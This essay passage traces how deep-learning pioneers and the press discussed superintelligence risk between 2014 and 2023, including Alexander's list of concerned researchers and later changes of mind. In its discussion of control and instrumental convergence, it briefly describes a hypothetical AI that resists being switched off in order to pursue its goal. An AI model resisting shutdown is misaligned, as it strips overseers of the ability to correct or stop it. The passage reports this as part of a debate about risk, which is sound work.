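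In February 2015, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a long interview with LeCun. Slashdot's *Facebook AI Director Discusses Deep Learning, Hype, and the Singularity* brought it to a wider audience. The interviewer, Lee Gomes, noted that LeCun had already disagreed with many of the Singularity movement's ideas and asked why the movement was popular in Silicon Valley. According to the extracts in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun said the phenomenon puzzled him. He repeated his point about sigmoids and said that Kurzweil sold a lot of books but, as far as he could tell, had contributed nothing to the science of AI. When Gomes suggested that LeCun did not expect people to download their consciousness into computers within 30 years, LeCun replied, "Not anytime soon."

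None of this addresses whether a machine with a badly specified goal would be dangerous, and Gomes did not ask about that in his questions about the movement. The year before, in a Reddit question session in May 2014, a member of the public had asked LeCun a better question: what did he think of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI? LeCun answered that machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence were still very far off, so people had time, but that they should take the problem as seriously as they had the dangers of biotechnology and nuclear technology.

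In the same session he warned against being fooled by anyone who claimed to have solved artificial general intelligence. "Ask them what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet," he wrote, as recorded in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. (MNIST is a standard test of reading handwritten digits.) His question is a sensible way to expose a false claim about an existing system, but it cannot test a claim about a system that nobody has built yet.

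### Hinton, Schmidhuber and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks and now worked part-time at Google, said little about superintelligence in his 2014 Reddit session, his answers from which were later collected in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (Hinton, 2016). When someone asked about abuses of machine intelligence, he replied that what mattered was "ethical deployment". He thought Google cared about using technology responsibly, and he was happy to work there but not to take money from the "defense" department.

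He was much more pessimistic when he met Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom had given a talk there urging AI researchers to consider ethics when designing their systems. An audience member objected that people could not even control computer worms. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated, because some people thought the problem was hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, and both groups concluded that nobody had to do anything now.

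At the end of that day, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could offer the usual justifications, but admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Raffi Khatchadourian, who was writing the New Yorker profile, then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. His one exception was a baby, who can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring". Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI something like the mother's hardwiring, so that it would care about people however intelligent it became. Hinton and Bostrom therefore agreed about how hard control would be but disagreed about whether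 to do anything about it.

This conversation is better evidence than most press remarks because Bostrom asked the questions himself and the reporter heard the answers. But it was short and ended when another scientist called everyone away for drinks.

Jürgen Schmidhuber answered a question about the threat from superintelligence on Reddit in March 2015. He guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans". FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* shows that he was still optimistic. He expected very intelligent machines to be interested mostly in one another, just as people are more interested in other people than in ants, and he noted that people have not exterminated ants despite being much more intelligent. He also thought that advanced robots would prefer the asteroid belt, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the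 sun's light and its oxygen makes robots rust.

That October, Stephen Hawking used ants to argue the opposite in his own Reddit session. He wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project does not hate ants but may still flood an anthill. Schmidhuber was thinking of ants as a whole, while Hawking was thinking of the ants in one valley. Humanity would be more like the ants in the valley, because nearly everyone lives on the planet where the machines would start. If more resources of any kind helped a machine achieve its goal, it would also have a reason to use the Earth's resources, even though the asteroid belt has more.

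Another Reddit user reminded Schmidhuber that he had once said all attempts to ensure that every AI was provably friendly were "doomed", because many people would give their machines conflicting goals. He did not withdraw this, but said that the biggest threat to people would, as always, come from other people.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, another pioneer of deep learning, worried mostly about misuse. In an interview that a LessWrong member quoted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he named military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs as greater concerns than computers taking over the world. But he also said, "We ought to be talking about these things." In another remark, collected by AI Impacts, he said he was not concerned about the warnings from Musk and Hawking but thought it was "fine that some people study the question".

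### "Evil" AI and "killer robots"

Reporters usually wanted to know whether people should be afraid, and often described the danger as something from a film. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) said the obsession with superintelligence was getting "bigger, and dumber". The magazine had asked researchers whether companies were keeping AI from running amok and whether AI research was inherently dangerous. It concluded that the researchers were not worried about superintelligence "sneaking up on them, now or in the future".

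That overstated what some of them believed. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but he also said that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Someone who read only the headline would not have expected him to want precautions.

In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) began with two new films about robots and the fear of "self-aware machines out to do harm". He reassured New York Times readers by previewing a robotics contest held by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. The robots would have an hour to finish eight tasks that would probably take a person less than ten minutes, and people would guide all of the robots wirelessly. The contest was good evidence that a Terminator was not about to appear. But the robots' difficulty with doors and ladders was weak evidence of how well a program might plan, write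 software or persuade people, and Omohundro's argument did not depend on a program having a body.

Reporters shared responsibility for this language with the researchers. The words "mischief" and "sentient" were in Fusion's printed questions, but "evil" was Ng's own word. When asked on Quora only whether AI was an existential threat, he still answered about "evil superintelligence". Universities exaggerated too. Polhemus (2015), writing for Littman's department at Brown, titled an account of Littman's essay *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, although the essay's argument from complexity theory fell well short of a refutation.

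When someone asked Hawking about evil AI, he corrected the premise, answering, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," according to the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015). This was a more accurate statement of the risk thinkers' position than most news stories about him had given. AI researchers who disagreed with that position could have started from the same correction, but few did in the press.

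### Alexander's list

In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam put together a selection of sceptical remarks about the danger of AI by researchers such as Littman and LeCun, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had long been part of the LessWrong community, replied with his own list in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

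Alexander included only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, an extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. He named ten living researchers: Stuart Russell, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton and Andrew Davison. He also named two who had died, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

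McAllester's entry is the most useful, because Lance Fortnow's 2009 account of him left out whether he thought an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Alexander quoted a newspaper in which McAllester called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his own blog, McAllester wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, so it seemed prudent to consider friendly AI. He expected early general AI to be safe and a good way to test ideas for later, more dangerous systems. McAllester, who chaired the AAAI subgroup on control, had therefore come to share much of Yudkowsky's concern, though not Yudkowsky's distrust of testing.

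Some of the other entries are weaker. Moravec expected robots to surpass people by 2050, but he welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Davison, who worked on robot vision, took the singularity seriously partly because of Kurzweil's book and said only that he was not "in the super-optimistic camp". Alexander's entry on Shanahan relied on a publisher's description of a forthcoming book. Omohundro had taught computer science and done important work in machine learning, but by 2015 he was one of the main thinkers behind the risk argument, so his agreement with it was unsurprising. Alexander also quoted Good on the intelligence explosion but left out the part that would have helped him most, Good's proviso that the machine be docile.

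Alexander thought that the sceptics and believers mostly agreed, rather than forming two hostile camps. In his reading, the sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that it would be foolish to ban AI research. The leaders of the risk movement agreed with both points. Both sides also thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic, though the sceptics put more stress on not panicking and the believers on starting the work.

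In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, Eric Horvitz compared the idea that an automated receptionist might take over the world to a kite evolving into a 747. He also said the stakes were high enough to justify "investing time and effort to be proactive", even if the chance of such scenarios was small.

This argument works well for Horvitz and LeCun but less well for Ng, who tolerated committees but thought that leaders were already spending too much on an imaginary danger. Alexander noted a more serious disagreement over whether people could deal with the danger when it arose or whether events would move too fast. He admitted seeing "less evidence than I'd like" that most AI researchers with opinions understood the second possibility. If they did not, the two groups were further apart than their similar recommendations suggested.

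Alexander's readers raised other objections. One compared the people on the list to the many astrophysicists who believe there is or was life on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about an idea are more likely to enter the field that studies it. Alexander replied that critics who rejected AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant would have "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy for different reasons. A third pointed out that Hawking and Musk had joined a public movement, while AI researchers had not.

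Alexander's list refuted the claim that no real expert is worried, but a list like his cannot show what most experts think. If only one researcher in a hundred were alarmed, a field of 3,000 would still provide 30 names, three times the number of living researchers he listed. Naam's selection had the same defect. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, made this point about collections of quotations in general and instead presented survey answers from 355 machine-learning researchers. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* on the Future of Life Institute's website, recommended Alexander's post as a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions. That description was too generous, because Alexander had deliberately left the sceptics off his list.

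### Later changes of mind

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI. jai's script for a video about the risk quotes him as saying "it's not clear to me that we can solve this problem", which is close to what he had told Khatchadourian about control in 2015. His actions had changed more than his opinion, since he had once thought the research too sweet to give up and had trusted Google to use it well. The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (June 2024) described him as a public authority on the threat. He joked, "My advice is to be seventy-six," when someone asked him about safeguards.

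Bengio's opinion changed more. Later in May 2023 he published an essay on how "rogue AIs" might arise, meaning autonomous systems that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he was setting out the arguments for his own benefit first, because "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He had been interested in the subject for about a decade, so he already knew of it when he told reporters he was not concerned.

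LeCun did not change his mind. He wrote on Quora that people "would have to be very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat, and that he did not believe they would have to be very smart to prevent it, according to City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought preventing it would take exceptional ability. In another remark, which Muehlhauser quoted on his website, LeCun compared a machine that took over the world to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no seat belts and no brakes. Carmakers fitted brakes from early on but sold cars for more than half a century before seat belts became standard.

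By 2023 LeCun's language was harsher. He told the BBC that talk of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous" and that the idea of AI taking over was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Some fears of AI are such projections, but instrumental convergence is not, because Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only to play more chess.

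Ng also remained a sceptic. In 2023 he and LeCun opposed a proposal, signed by Russell and Bengio, to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng distinguished real harms, such as bias and lost jobs, from speculative worries about "evil sentient killer robots". But the same year he wrote publicly that he did not understand how AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked who could give him a thoughtful explanation, a request he had not made in the interviews about Mars.

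LeCun worked for Facebook, later renamed Meta, until 2025. Mitchell introduces him as executive chairman of AMI Labs in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history. Longterm Wiki still lists him among the most prominent sceptics of existential risk. He, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Few people knew the technology better than these three, but they disagreed about whether it could destroy humanity.
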